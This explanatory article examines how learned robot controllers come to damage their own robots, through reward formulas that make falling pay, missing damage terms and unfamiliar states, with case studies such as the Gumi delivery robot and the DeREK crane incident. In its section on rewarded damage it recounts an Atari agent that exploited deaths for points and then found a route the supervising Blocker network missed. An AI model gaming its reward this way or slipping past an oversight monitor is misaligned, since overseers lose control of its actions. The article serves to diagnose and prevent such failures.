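# Self-Destructive Decisions by Learning Robots: How They Arise and How to Detect Them

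## What counts as a self-destructive decision in a robot

A robot senses its surroundings, computes what to do and moves. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote that computation by hand. In many legged and humanoid robots, robot arms and driverless cars, a neural network now does some or all of it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from data. Training produces movements that nobody knew how to program, but it also produces mistakes. Some of these wreck the robot, such as stepping off an edge or driving a joint until the gears strip.

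A self-destructive decision is an action that the robot's own control software chooses, that damages or destroys the robot, and that no designer or operator wanted. "Decision" here means only that the software computed a command and sent it to the motors. The damage can be sudden, as in a fall, or slow, as when a way of walking overheats a knee motor within the hour. Ordinary wear that the designer accepted does not count.

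### Faults, lost links, attacks and orders

In many cases, we can tell whether a robot's software or its body caused the harm by asking whether a mechanically sound robot would also have been harmed if it had carried out the same commands exactly. If so, the software's decision was bad. If not, the cause was in the body, as when a robot falls because its ankle snapped mid-stride, even though every command was harmless.

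Sensor faults are harder to classify. If a laser scanner fails and shows clear floor where there is a stairwell, the hardware is broken, but the command to drive forward came from the software and would also wreck a robot with no faults. It makes most sense to call this a self-destructive decision caused by a hardware fault, and to record both the decision and the fault.

Public records seldom have enough detail to apply the test. *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an entry in the AI-incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), groups together robots that lost control, hit barriers, thrashed and broke at the waist. The entry, which has an AI-generated summary, attributes the damage to a malfunction of "the AI system". But a robot's waist can break because the metal was weak or because a command overloaded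 it, and the entry doesn't include enough information to tell which happened.

A lost connection is also easy to mistake for a decision, but what the robot's software does after losing it could be a self-destructive decision in its own right. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid toppled onto its back and flailed its arms and legs after its remote-control link reportedly failed, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). Engineers tried to hold it down and could not immediately switch it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributed the behaviour to "a technical malfunction rather than the robot acting independently". A dead link explains why the operators lost control but not the flailing, because motors turn only when something on board drives them.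 Neither outlet reported whether a learned policy, a hand-written routine or a faulty motor circuit was driving them.

Most attacks by outsiders are easier to classify. Vandals destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that could not move by itself and travelled by hitchhiking, and no software decision was involved. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of people's reactions to a robot's shutdown, cites the case for the strength of the public response. Attacks that work through the software are harder to classify, as when somebody covers a camera or lures a robot towards a drop. The attacker is to blame, but the engineer still has a weakness to repair, since dirt on the lens could expose it too.

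A decision does not count as self-destructive if the robot's operators or designers intended the damage. A one-way attack drone may use its own software to choose every detail of its course into the target, but its operators wanted it to crash. The same goes for a driverless car whose designers had it hit a wall rather than a pedestrian. This boundary is the least firm, because designers rarely write down how much damage to the robot they would accept to complete the task. A delivery firm may accept a scratched casing but not a broken leg. If nobody set the limit beforehand, people have to judge after the damage whether it was unwanted.

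### How a learned controller works

The controller is the part of the software that moves the body, and it runs in a loop. Sensors measure joint angles, the tilt of the body, perhaps the force under each foot, and cameras supply images. From these the software usually forms a state estimate, its computed belief about the robot's own position, motion and surroundings. The policy, which is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next, takes this as input and produces a list of numbers, often a target angle for every joint. A simple rule at each joint then converts the target into a turning force, or torque:

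torque = *a* × (target angle − measured angle) − *b* × joint speed

Here *a* sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and *b* damps the motion. The joint moves, the robot's situation changes, and the sensors take new readings, in a cycle called closed-loop control. Even a robot with no faults can damage itself under this formula, because a target far from the present angle produces a large torque, and the motor applies it unless some limit prevents it.

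*Introducing Helix 02*, from the American company Figure, describes humanoid software in which one layer sets joint targets 200 times a second and a layer beneath it handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. New joint targets arrive every five milliseconds, too quickly for a person to approve each one.

Because every action changes the next input, one error can lead to more. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, lists these compounding errors among the things that undermine learned policies in use, along with shifts away from training conditions. Suppose a policy has a probability *e* of issuing a wrong command at each step of a run of *T* steps. If mistakes don't affect later commands, the expected number of wrong commands is *eT*. If the first mistake instead puts the robot in an unfamiliar state, one unlike those in the training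 data, and every later command is wrong too, the expected number is roughly *eT*²/2 when mistakes are rare. With *e* at one in ten thousand and *T* at 1,000, which is five seconds at 200 commands a second, the expected number is 0.1 in the first case and nearly 50 in the second. This is a worst case, since feedback also lets a well-trained policy recover from errors, as a good walking robot does after a shove.

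Policies get their behaviour in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and after each step receives a reward, a number that the designer's formula computes from what happened. Training adjusts the policy so that the sum of rewards over a run, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ, is as high as possible on average. Simulation makes it practical to give the policy a very large amount of practice. The French site Aruco relays Figure's statement that it trained its balance layer in more than 200,000 simulated environments, with over 1,000 hours of human motion data, and that the result replaces some 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A simulated fall does no damage, and the program sets the robot back on its feet. This makes the method convenient, but it is also one reason why training can fail to account for the damage a real fall does.

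In imitation learning, people perform a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training fits the network to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded situation. Agia credits this approach, at large scale, with the most compelling results so far in robot manipulation (handling objects). In pure imitation, the training objective has no term for damage, so the policy learns only the care that demonstrators showed in the situations they recorded. If they never let the arm near the table edge, the recordings contain no examples of what to do there.

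A vision-language-action model extends the same idea. It is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, so one model can serve many tasks. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented one, Gemini Robotics 2, which it says can make a humanoid robot walk, crouch, stretch and handle objects to tidy a room.

These models rarely work alone. A planner, the part that chooses routes, goals or steps, passes its choices to a lower controller. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* pairs the vision-language-action model with a separate model for detailed plans, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a set-up in which the planning model calls movement models or navigation programs as tools. The layers run at different speeds. In Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, the upper layer interpreted the scene and the instruction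 seven to nine times a second while the lower one issued 200 commands a second, or 22 to 29 for every update from above. Between updates, the lower layer works from an interpretation that may already be out of date. Because the planner chooses the goal, the controller can also carry out a disastrous plan without making any error of its own.

### Why no wish to die is needed

A robot can destroy itself without any representation of its own destruction. A person who takes their own life has some idea of death and acts on it, whereas a robot's policy computes joint targets and its planner ranks steps. If the result destroys the robot, the software left the robot's survival out of the computation, gave it the wrong weight, or predicted the outcome incorrectly.

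Training does not account for a robot's survival when no variable represents damage. For example, a simulator that models gravity and contact but not gear teeth cannot penalise a motion for stripping them, so training treats that motion like any other.

A penalty for damage that is too small is harder to notice than a missing one, because the designer did consider damage. Suppose a reward formula gives a robot 10 points for crossing a room in time and deducts 3 for a hard landing. A leap that cracks a knee earns a net 7 points, while a careful walk that arrives late earns none, so the robot learns to leap. The software has correctly followed the formula, and the fault is that the 3-point penalty is too small.

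Misjudgement can occur even when the robot's objective gives the right weight to damage. The software predicts a safe outcome, or acts as though one were certain, because its state estimate is wrong or its training never covered the situation. Possible examples are the Unitree H1 humanoid that thrashed while hanging from a crane, described in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), and the robotaxi that drove into a flood.

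"Self-destructive" here means that the robot issued the command that damaged it. The term does not imply that the robot intended the damage, though people tend to read it that way, as the best-known case shows.

### The "robot suicide" in Gumi

In August 2023 the South Korean city of Gumi began using a delivery robot from the Californian company Bear Robotics to carry documents in its offices. Unlike most delivery robots, it could call the lift and change floors. On 20 June 2024 people found it broken on the stairs between the second and first floors of the city council building, after it fell about two metres. Officials who saw the accident said the robot had spun in place and then suddenly rushed towards the stairs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs*.

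Local media ran headlines asking why the robot, a diligent civil servant, had done it and whether the work had been too hard. AFP relayed these headlines internationally in a report published by Jiji Press as *韓国初のロボット公務員が使用不能に 「投身」?* (2024), which opened with a line about the country's first robot suicide. The report later quoted a city official who said the cause was still under investigation and witnesses had seen the robot circling "as if something was there". The company had collected the pieces for analysis.

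Very little has emerged since. NDTV wrote that officials suspected a navigational error, a sensor failure or a programming bug, but it dated the fall to 27 June, a day after AFP had reported it, so its account deserves some caution. Channel 24's *СМИ пишут о первом самоубийстве робота, но это не совсем правда* noted that Bear's robots carry a camera and a laser scanner. It called an ordinary technical fault the most likely cause, but gave no evidence for any particular fault. More than two years later, DNA India's *कभी बच्चे की पिटाई, कभी सुसाइड* (2026) still described the exact cause as unclear, and found no evidence of stress or of a deliberate choice. Bear Robotics does not appear to have published the result of its analysis.

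The robot's circling, the behavior that most suggested a troubled mind, fits nearly every explanation. The robot could have circled because of a false obstacle in its map, losing track of its position, or a failing wheel drive. Some navigation programs deliberately turn a stuck robot in place so its sensors can scan the surroundings. Laser scanners are also known to have difficulty with descending stairs, because a level beam passes over the drop and detects only the far wall, but nobody has shown that this happened in Gumi. City staff told The Asia Business Daily that they monitored the robot in real time and managed it remotely, so the public record does not rule out a bad remote command or a lost connection.

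Under the definition above, the Gumi robot's fall is at most a suspected case of a self-destructive decision. It would count if the cause was a navigation error, or if a dead scanner led the robot to decide badly, in which case a hardware fault would be behind the decision. It would not count if the wheel drive failed. None of these reports established whether the robot's navigation was learned or hand-written, so the fall is not evidence about learned policies in particular.

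Research on how people see robots helps explain why the story spread. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants watched videos of people mistreating robots. They tended to assess a six-legged "spider" in technical terms and to compare a four-legged Unitree robot to a defenceless animal or a child. The Gumi robot, built by a maker of robot waiters, was hardly lifelike, but it had a civil servant's identity card and office hours from nine to six, and one official called it "one of us". Perhaps people sympathised with it because of its job rather than its appearance. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) reported on a study in which 164 people considered workplace accidents and tended to blame the robot only if they believed it acted autonomously. A word like "suicide" is harmful because it leads people to assume a motive before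 anyone has checked the logs.

Once the logs show that the software chose the damaging action, the error can be in the training objective, the controller or the planner. The objective may have rewarded the damage or not counted it. The controller may have issued a harmful command in response to an unfamiliar state or a false reading. The planner may have failed to account for, or underestimated, the danger to the robot of a route, goal or step.

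## Checking whether the training objective rewards or ignores damage

The training objective is the easiest of these to check, because most of the work requires only the reward formula, the list of events that end a training run, and some arithmetic.

### When ending a run pays

A simulated robot trains in runs of perhaps 10 or 20 seconds. A run stops at its time limit, or earlier if the robot falls or breaks some other rule. An early stop is called a termination, and the robot gets no points after it. In *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a run stopped when the four-legged robot fell over or hit its own body with a leg, and every later step scored zero. Termination punishes the robot only if it would otherwise have gained points, because a robot that would have lost points gets a higher total by ending the run early.

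Most training programs also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, so that a reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. A constant reward of *r* per step, continued for ever, is then worth

*r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − γ)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the robot loses 0.05 points at every step whatever it does, perhaps because the penalty for motor effort exceeds the reward for moving. If it stays up indefinitely, its discounted total is −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5. If a fall ends the episode and the formula deducts 2 points for it, training favours falling, because −2 is better than −5. If the formula deducts 10 points, training favours staying up.

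A fall with penalty *P* gives a higher return than carrying on whenever −*P* > *V*, where *V* is the discounted total reward the robot can expect from carrying on. If the robot loses *c* points at every step, the condition becomes *P* < *c*/(1 − γ). The condition is the same if the fall takes a second to bring about, because the delay discounts both sides equally.

*V* depends on what the policy can do at that stage of training, so it can be negative even in a task where a skilled walker would earn plenty of reward. A robot that still stumbles earns little and is penalized for every jerk of its motors. If it learns to fall quickly at this point, it may never practise long enough to walk well. The warning sign in the training logs is that runs get shorter while the total reward rises.

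A robot that reaches its 20-second time limit hasn't failed, but a program that counts the time-out as a termination trains the policy as if no reward could follow. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the paper behind legged_gym, a training program for legged robots, instead adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to receive. This raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on both flat and rough ground. Anyone checking an objective should therefore find out which events the program treats as terminations, as well as how much reward the robot loses for each.

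A designer can also create the problem without changing the fall penalty. Adding the same number *b* to every step's reward does not affect which behaviour is best in a task that never ends. Where runs can end, it adds *b*(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of a run of *n* steps, which favours long runs if *b* is positive and short runs if *b* is negative.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved an extreme version of this for AIXI, an idealised learning agent that no computer can run, and related agents. These agents' world models assign probabilities to the next observation that can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpreted the shortfall as the probability that no further observation arrives, which for the agent amounts to death. They showed that an agent maximising expected reward behaves exactly as if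 death were a state that it can never leave and that gives zero reward forever.

An action that leads to certain death is worth 0. If all rewards are negative, every other action is worth less than 0, so an agent that knows how its environment works chooses the fatal one. If no reward is negative and some other action is worth more than 0, the agent avoids the fatal one. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to make an agent that avoided death choose it, because the shift lowers the value of every other action but leaves the value of death at 0.

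*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the link between missing probability and death as an interpretation. Robot training doesn't need this interpretation because the program stops adding up rewards at a termination, so the theorem reduces to the fall arithmetic with *P* set to zero. The theorem is still about perfect maximisers, and Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently. A real policy may never come across the fatal action during training.

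One practical solution is to prevent any step from scoring below zero. LeggedGym-Ex, a derivative of legged_gym that keeps most of its conventions, has a setting for this. The defaults in its *legged_robot_config.py* allow only positive rewards, set the discount factor to 0.99 and apply no penalty for termination. The documentation gives no reason for allowing only positive rewards, but doing so means that ending a run can never score higher than continuing it, even with no penalty for falling.

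Clipping, however, removes the penalty for extra torque once a step's total reward falls below zero. Suppose a step earns 0.3 points for following the commanded speed and loses 0.4 for motor torque. The program raises the total of −0.1 to 0. If the robot had thrashed ten times as hard and lost 4 points, the program would still have raised the total to 0. The torque penalty therefore stops working when the robot has lost its footing and is earning little, which is when violent movements are most likely. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) instead kept rewards from going negative by multiplying a survival reward of 0 or 1 by an efficiency score between 0 and 1, so a wasteful step can still score lower than a merely clumsy one.

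### When damage brings a reward

In the cases so far, dying is attractive because it stops a loss, but it can also be attractive because of what happens next. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied learning agents in Atari games, including Road Runner, where a bird collects points while a coyote chases it. Agents in this game were already known to find a "Score Exploit", in which they die at a precise moment on Level 1 and so repeat part of that level. An agent that plays the harder Level 2 badly earns more points this way than by advancing, although the game's designers meant losing a life to be a punishment.

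Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent the deaths by having a person watch the agent play for about four and a half hours and overrule any action that was about to lose it a life. They then trained a second network, the Blocker, to do the same. This worked for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed back almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The agent had found a new version of the exploit, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until the coyote killed it. It seldom visited that part of the screen, and the Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. As long as the objective rewarded dying, training favoured any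 way of dying that the Blocker missed.

A simulated robot can be reset after it breaks a leg, so it may learn habits that only make sense in simulation. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trained a legged robot to reach a target within a time limit and gave the main reward only near the end of each run. The paper warns of policies that jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulated run ends before the robot lands, but a physical robot would crash. A simple check is to continue the simulation for a few seconds past the point where training would have stopped it and inspect the robot's state.

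The most direct evidence that training can produce self-damage comes from researchers who wanted robots to break themselves. *Robots that redesign themselves through kinematic self-destruction* (Yu and Kriegman, 2026) describes legged robots built from modules held together with hot glue. In the simulator, a connection broke when the bending torque on it passed a threshold between 20 and 25 newton-metres. Reinforcement learning produced policies that broke modules off and walked on the remaining ones, and the researchers merged these policies into a single network. One physical robot snapped a joint in 12 seconds with three pushes of its "tail". This damage doesn't count as a self-destructive decision because the researchers intended it, but they used an ordinary training method.

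On 100 simulated four-module bodies that had not appeared in training, the self-breaking policy averaged 0.168 metres per second, against 0.080 for a policy that could not shed modules. The obvious reading is that the policy learned to damage the robot because the damage improved its movement. The reward formula complicates this. Besides speed and a small term for moving in a straight line, it contains the term

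−0.2 × |connections left − 2|

which Yu and Kriegman describe as a gentle penalty on unnecessary module loss. But four modules in a chain or tree have three connections, so an intact robot loses 0.2 points at every step until one breaks. That is more than the whole speed term at 0.168 metres per second. On the published formula, breaking one connection would pay even if the robot walked no faster afterwards.

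To avoid this problem, they also compared removing the module the policy chose with removing a different one chosen at random, on the eight bodies used in training. Robots that lost the policy's choice travelled further (*p* = 0.033, a modest result from eight bodies), and the connection term can't explain the difference because both groups lost a module. In tests on three unfamiliar physical bodies, the self-breaking policy produced better movement on two. On the third, the intact robot travelled further but in a less useful direction. So movement seems to have guided which module the policy destroyed, but the decision to destroy one may owe more to the 0.2 points. A designer who had not noticed the extra connection in the formula could have produced the same behaviour by accident.

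### Damage that costs nothing

More often, the objective has no term for damage. The policy then uses as much force as the task rewards, which varies from task to task. Getting up off the floor is a useful example, because a robot can do it slowly or by flinging its limbs about.

In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1, a medium-sized humanoid, to stand up using a two-stage method they call HumanUP. In Stage I, the policy only had to find a way to stand up, with very weak penalties on how it used its motors. It found one that took less than a second. In Stage II, a new policy learned to follow that motion slowed down eightfold, under strong penalties on jerky commands and fast joint movement.

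They scored each policy for torque safety. The score starts at 1 and loses half the average torque, expressed as a fraction of each motor's limit, and half the share of readings above 80 per cent of the limit. These are the simulation results for getting up from the back and from the front:

| Start | Policy | Success | Energy measure | Torque safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | Stage I only | 24.8% | 1,311 | 0.57 |
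| Back | Animation rewards | 92.6% | 650 | 0.72 |
| Back | Full HumanUP | 95.3% | 92 | 0.93 |
| Front | Stage I only | 27.6% | 1,213 | 0.67 |
| Front | Animation rewards | 99.0% | 1,015 | 0.67 |
| Front | Full HumanUP | 92.1% | 70 | 0.94 |

The "animation rewards" policy used a reward scheme that Tao and colleagues had designed for animated characters, which have no motors to damage. When the robot started on its front, this policy succeeded more often than HumanUP but used more than 14 times the energy. When the robot started on its back, the policy learned to keep jumping after standing up. Selecting a policy by success rate alone would have favored the one that put more strain on the robot.

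The table doesn't isolate the effect of torque limits, although He and colleagues present it under a heading about ignoring them. The animation scheme also had torque limits, which changed in steps during training. The Stage I policy trained from only one starting pose with a simplified body model, so some of its low success rate is unrelated to force. Nobody saw these policies break a robot, because the researchers thought them too rough to try on the G1; large torques overheat motors and damage mechanical parts. The comparison does show that a policy can learn the task while its motors run close to their limits, and that the success rate doesn't reveal this.

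Even when the reward penalises effort, the penalty may be too small to matter. Kim, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots*, trained a simulated two-legged robot with powered toes and found that the policy "occasionally converged" on unrealistic postures that kept excessive torque on particular joints. Their published reward deducts 0.0001 points per watt of power. At walking speed the robot drew about 260 watts, a deduction of 0.026 points, while it could earn up to 2.5 points for following the commanded speed. Doubling its power use would have added a deduction equal to about one per cent of that maximum. The penalty is also based on the whole robot's power, so it can stay small when one joint is badly overloaded and several others are idle.

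The researchers added a separate penalty for each motor. The program keeps a running average, over about three seconds, of the square of the motor's torque relative to what it can sustain. It deducts points when this average approaches a threshold too quickly for the margin that remains. The researchers tuned the thresholds by hand to discourage bad postures rather than deriving them from heat measurements, and they did not report how often the overloaded postures appeared before and after the change. They ran these tests only in simulation, so the overloaded joints damaged nothing.

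Slow damage is especially easy to leave out. The training runs in the biped study lasted 20 seconds, so a knee that would overheat within an hour of use never does so in training. Longer runs alone would not solve this. At 50 commands a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives ten seconds after the action that caused it keeps only 0.7 per cent of its weight (0.99⁵⁰⁰), and one that arrives after a minute keeps almost none. The formula has to penalize an early sign of the damage, such as torque or estimated motor temperature, at the moment the robot causes it.

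Data from real robots can hide damage in a different way if engineers throw away the runs that ended in a wreck. The policy then learns from a one-sided history, as AIXI does because it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI therefore grows more confident that its surroundings are safe each time it survives a risk. A simulator avoids this bias by recording every fall.

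An engineer can find such omissions by listing the ways the robot's body actually breaks, using repair records if there are any, and checking that a reward term or termination condition responds to each one. If nothing in the simulator represents a failure, as with the gear teeth in the earlier example, no choice of reward weights will make the policy avoid it.

### Remedies and how they fail

The simplest remedy is a larger fall penalty. By the arithmetic above, it removes the incentive to fall once it exceeds *c*/(1 − γ). The bipeds had a penalty of 200 points and a discount factor of 0.99, so they would gain by falling only if they were losing more than 2 points per step. However, a penalty this large can make the policy timid. *Deployment Ready RL*, a talk from the robotics company Humanoid, describes "Drunken Robot Syndrome" in an otherwise impressive humanoid that took small stutter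 steps to orient itself. The talk suggests that the robot learned to put staying upright above everything else because falling carried the largest penalty in training. The speaker is an experienced practitioner but presents no experiment to support this explanation. A fixed penalty also doesn't make falls gentler, because once the robot can no longer save itself, the penalty is the same however hard it lands, and the run may end before the impact.

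Even a sufficient penalty does not guarantee that the policy will avoid the penalized act. Saunders and colleagues gave some agents a penalty larger than any score they could earn afterwards. In Road Runner the margin was 15,000 points. The agents died much less often, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero. The researchers investigated why in Pong, where the forbidden act was to steer the paddle too near the bottom of the screen. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted this about once in 80 games while it continued to learn, but never when learning was switched off and random choices were removed. Apparently, the network stopped encountering the penalty once it had learned to avoid it, and further training then overwrote what it had learned. Engineers should therefore recheck that a policy avoids damage after every further round of training.

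A survival bonus works from the other side, by paying the robot a little for each step it stays up, but the robot can collect the bonus by standing still. Suppose the bonus is *b* per step, walking earns an extra *m*, and a walking robot has a probability *p* of falling at each step of the program, with no separate fall penalty. Standing is worth *b*/(1 − γ) and walking (*b* + *m*)/(1 − γ + γ*p*). Walking wins only if

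*m*/*b* > γ*p*/(1 − γ)

When γ is 0.99, the right-hand side is 99*p*. For training the Unitree G1, zeulewan's *Parameter Tuning Guide* lists a survival bonus of 0.15 and a reward of up to 1.0 for following the commanded speed. These values look safe, since standing still would earn more reward than walking only if the robot fell more often than about once in 15 steps.

But a robot that stands still usually gets part of the speed reward too. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the speed reward is proportional to exp(−error²/0.25). A robot told to walk at half a metre per second therefore earns exp(−1), or 37 per cent of the maximum, for standing still. If the G1's speed term has the same shape, standing earns 0.52 per time step and perfect walking earns 1.15. Standing then earns more overall if the walking robot falls more often than about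 once in 80 time steps. At 50 time steps a second, a robot still learning to walk that stays up for a second and a half at a time would earn more by not moving.

Something like this may have happened in *Legged robots stand still*, a request for help on a robotics forum. The user had applied the reward terms for one four-legged robot, ANYmal, to another, the solo12, which fell several times and then stood still instead of following its speed commands. Nobody established the cause, which could equally have been a torque penalty that didn't suit the solo12. Either way, a robot that never moves will rarely damage itself, so a check that measures only damage would pass it.

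Torque penalties cover forces that a fall penalty misses, but their weight is hard to choose. The bipeds' power penalty was apparently too small to prevent bad postures. When He and colleagues applied all their penalties from the start of training, instead of introducing them in Stage II, the policy never learned to get up. With the full two-stage version, the physical robot got up in 78.3 per cent of trials, against 41.7 per cent for the manufacturer's hand-made routine, and its arm motors stayed cooler because it relied on the stronger legs. A planner can also give damage too little weight, as the robotaxi's did when it assigned a pole a low damage score. Every penalty also lowers the reward for each step, so adding one to protect the motors can push *V* below −*P* and make falling the higher-reward choice. Designers therefore need to compare *V* with −*P* again whenever a weight changes.

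A hard constraint ends the run as soon as the robot exceeds a limit, so no one has to decide how large a penalty damage should carry. Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) used hard constraints in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* to train a two-wheeled robot to do front flips. A run ended if the wheels hit the ground too fast, the joints drew too much power, or a motor exceeded its torque limit, among other conditions. They chose this approach because the robot could not recover from these violations. Too much current shuts it down, and a hard landing can fracture it instantly. They began with loose limits and tightened them as the policy improved, because strict limits at the start can stop it from learning anything.

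*CaT* (2024) gives another reason not to end the run at every violation: a robot that has strayed into a forbidden region gets no practice in coming back. It proposes that a violation end the future rewards only with some probability, which grows with the size of the violation up to a cap. If the cap is 0.5 and the violation is half the reference maximum, the probability is 0.25. This makes sense for a joint that briefly turns too fast, but less for a landing that cracks the frame.

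A constraint of this kind, whether strict or graded, only works if the robot's expected future reward is positive. The bicycle study states that with a positive reward at each step, a policy that violates limits earns less. If the expected future total is −5 instead, a violation with a termination probability of 0.25 improves it to −3.75, and certain termination improves it to 0. The robot would then learn to exceed its torque limit to avoid further negative rewards. These limits also apply only during training. A policy that has learned to respect them in a simulator may still exceed them on the physical robot, unless separate software or the motor electronics enforce them.

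For most robots, it makes sense to combine three measures. Rewards that stay positive remove the incentive to fall, limits that end the run suit sudden damage, and penalties on individual motors suit damage that builds up. An engineer can then test the result by running the policy with each penalty raised and lowered in turn, and by recording peak torque, landing speed and distance travelled separately from the total reward. These separate measurements are needed because a robot that wears itself out can get the same total reward as a careful one if its other rewards offset the penalties.

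### The Beijing sprint

The 100-metre final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing on 26 August 2026 shows how little an outsider can infer without knowing the training objective. The winner, a Tiangong Ultra from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, finished in 8.64 seconds. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that the winner and several others then ran into a padded barrier behind the finish line. Sparks flew from some robots, staff sprayed those on the ground with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers.

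AP did not report the training objectives, so the crashes alone are not evidence of a badly designed reward. The policies may have been trained to reach the line with nothing in the reward about stopping afterwards, which would make the crashes a larger version of the last-moment lunge. But the robots may have learned to brake and had too little track to do it in. An operator may have sent the stop command late, or a leg may have failed at full speed. The sparks could have come from the collision or from motors already strained by the sprint. The padding suggests that the organisers expected some robots not to stop in time, and the teams may have accepted the damage in exchange for a record. In that case the crashes would not count as self-destructive decisions.

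The reward formula and the training set-up would quickly narrow down the possible causes. If the training runs stopped at the finish line, nothing in training rewarded the policy for braking beyond it. If they continued past the line and collisions reduced the reward, the next step is to examine what the controller did on the track.

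## Checking what the controller does with unfamiliar states and false readings

Even with a sound training objective, a controller can wreck its robot in an unfamiliar state or after a false reading. The reward formula won't reveal either problem, so an engineer has to check whether the commands the controller sends in these cases move the robot back towards a normal state or further from it.

### DeREK on the crane

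On 19 July 2025, Cix Liv of REK, a robot-combat company in San Francisco, posted a video of a humanoid named DeREK hanging from a crane. The robot flails its arms and legs until the whole apparatus crashes down, narrowly missing people nearby (Ngo, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, 2025). Liv asked viewers to spread the video so that he could pay for repairs, though Futurism also quoted him as saying the robot still walked. He explained the thrashing by saying, "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

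The public record is thin. Nobody had independently verified the clip when Ngo wrote, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. Ngo identified the robot as a Unitree H1 and Futurism as a G1, while Fox News placed the event in a factory in China. Liv's explanation is still worth taking seriously, because he was there and it blames his own team. If he is right, the thrashing probably developed like this:

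1. REK started the policy while the robot was hanging. Liv said so.
2. The policy had practised only, or almost only, with its feet on the ground. This is inference, since REK does not appear to have published anything about the training, but it fits normal practice. The *FALCON Deployment Guide*, written for a learned controller that runs on Unitree humanoids, tells users to make sure the feet touch the ground before they start it.
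3. The policy's corrections stopped working. On the floor, the robot's weight and friction hold the foot still, so turning the ankle tips the whole body. In the air, the same command mostly tips the foot. This follows from mechanics, but nobody reported measuring it on DeREK.
4. The tilt or swing continued, and the policy sent larger corrections. This is inference. Many walking policies take their own recent commands as inputs along with the sensor readings, so a tilt that persists after a strong command is itself an unusual input.
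5. The moving legs pushed back on the body, which swung further and produced readings even less like those in training. This is also inference.
6. The robot thrashed hard enough to bring down the crane. The video shows this.

Ground contact can greatly change the effect of a command. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid that was standing on the floor while software gradually moved its joint targets towards the starting pose of a learned policy. Its ankles rotated the entire body forward by 20 degrees within two seconds, which set off a tilt alarm. If the robot had been in the air, the same commands would mainly have rearranged its limbs. The eventual solution was to hold the pose still and blend in the policy's commands over three seconds.

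The loop between strange inputs and strange outputs can shrink or amplify the robot's deviation from normal. If each command multiplies the deviation by *g*, an initial deviation *d* becomes *dg*ⁿ after *n* commands. At 50 commands a second, a *g* of 0.95 shrinks the deviation to about a thirteenth within a second, and a *g* of 1.05 makes it more than 11 times as large. The same policy network can have a *g* below 1 when the robot is on the floor and above 1 when it is in the air. On a real robot, the deviation stops growing when the motors reach their limits, by which time the limbs are moving about as violently as they can.

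An experiment in *HAFO* (2025), which presents a humanoid controller designed to handle strong outside forces, is the closest thing to a controlled version of DeREK's accident. When the researchers hung the robot from a rope, a baseline policy responded to the swinging as if the robot were losing its balance, and the robot oscillated violently. The HAFO policy, trained for such forces, could start while the robot was hanging, and the robot soon settled. This supports the inferred steps of the accident, though the robot and policy were different from DeREK's.

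An unfamiliar state doesn't always start the loop. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024), a person took over the arms of a Unitree H1 and waved them while a learned policy controlled the rest of the body. Training had not included this situation, yet the robot kept its balance. The outcome probably differed from DeREK's because the H1's feet were on the floor, so its leg movements still corrected its balance. States are more worrying when a correction no longer has its usual effect, or has the opposite effect.

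A hardware fault is another possible explanation for DeREK's bad commands. eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will 'Be The Next UFC'* (2025) stated that the robot "lost his stability sensors", but this is probably a loose paraphrase. The article drew on an interview by the journalist Ashlee Vance, and a later Futurism article (2025) quoted Vance's own wording, that the robot could not "depend on its usual stability mechanisms".

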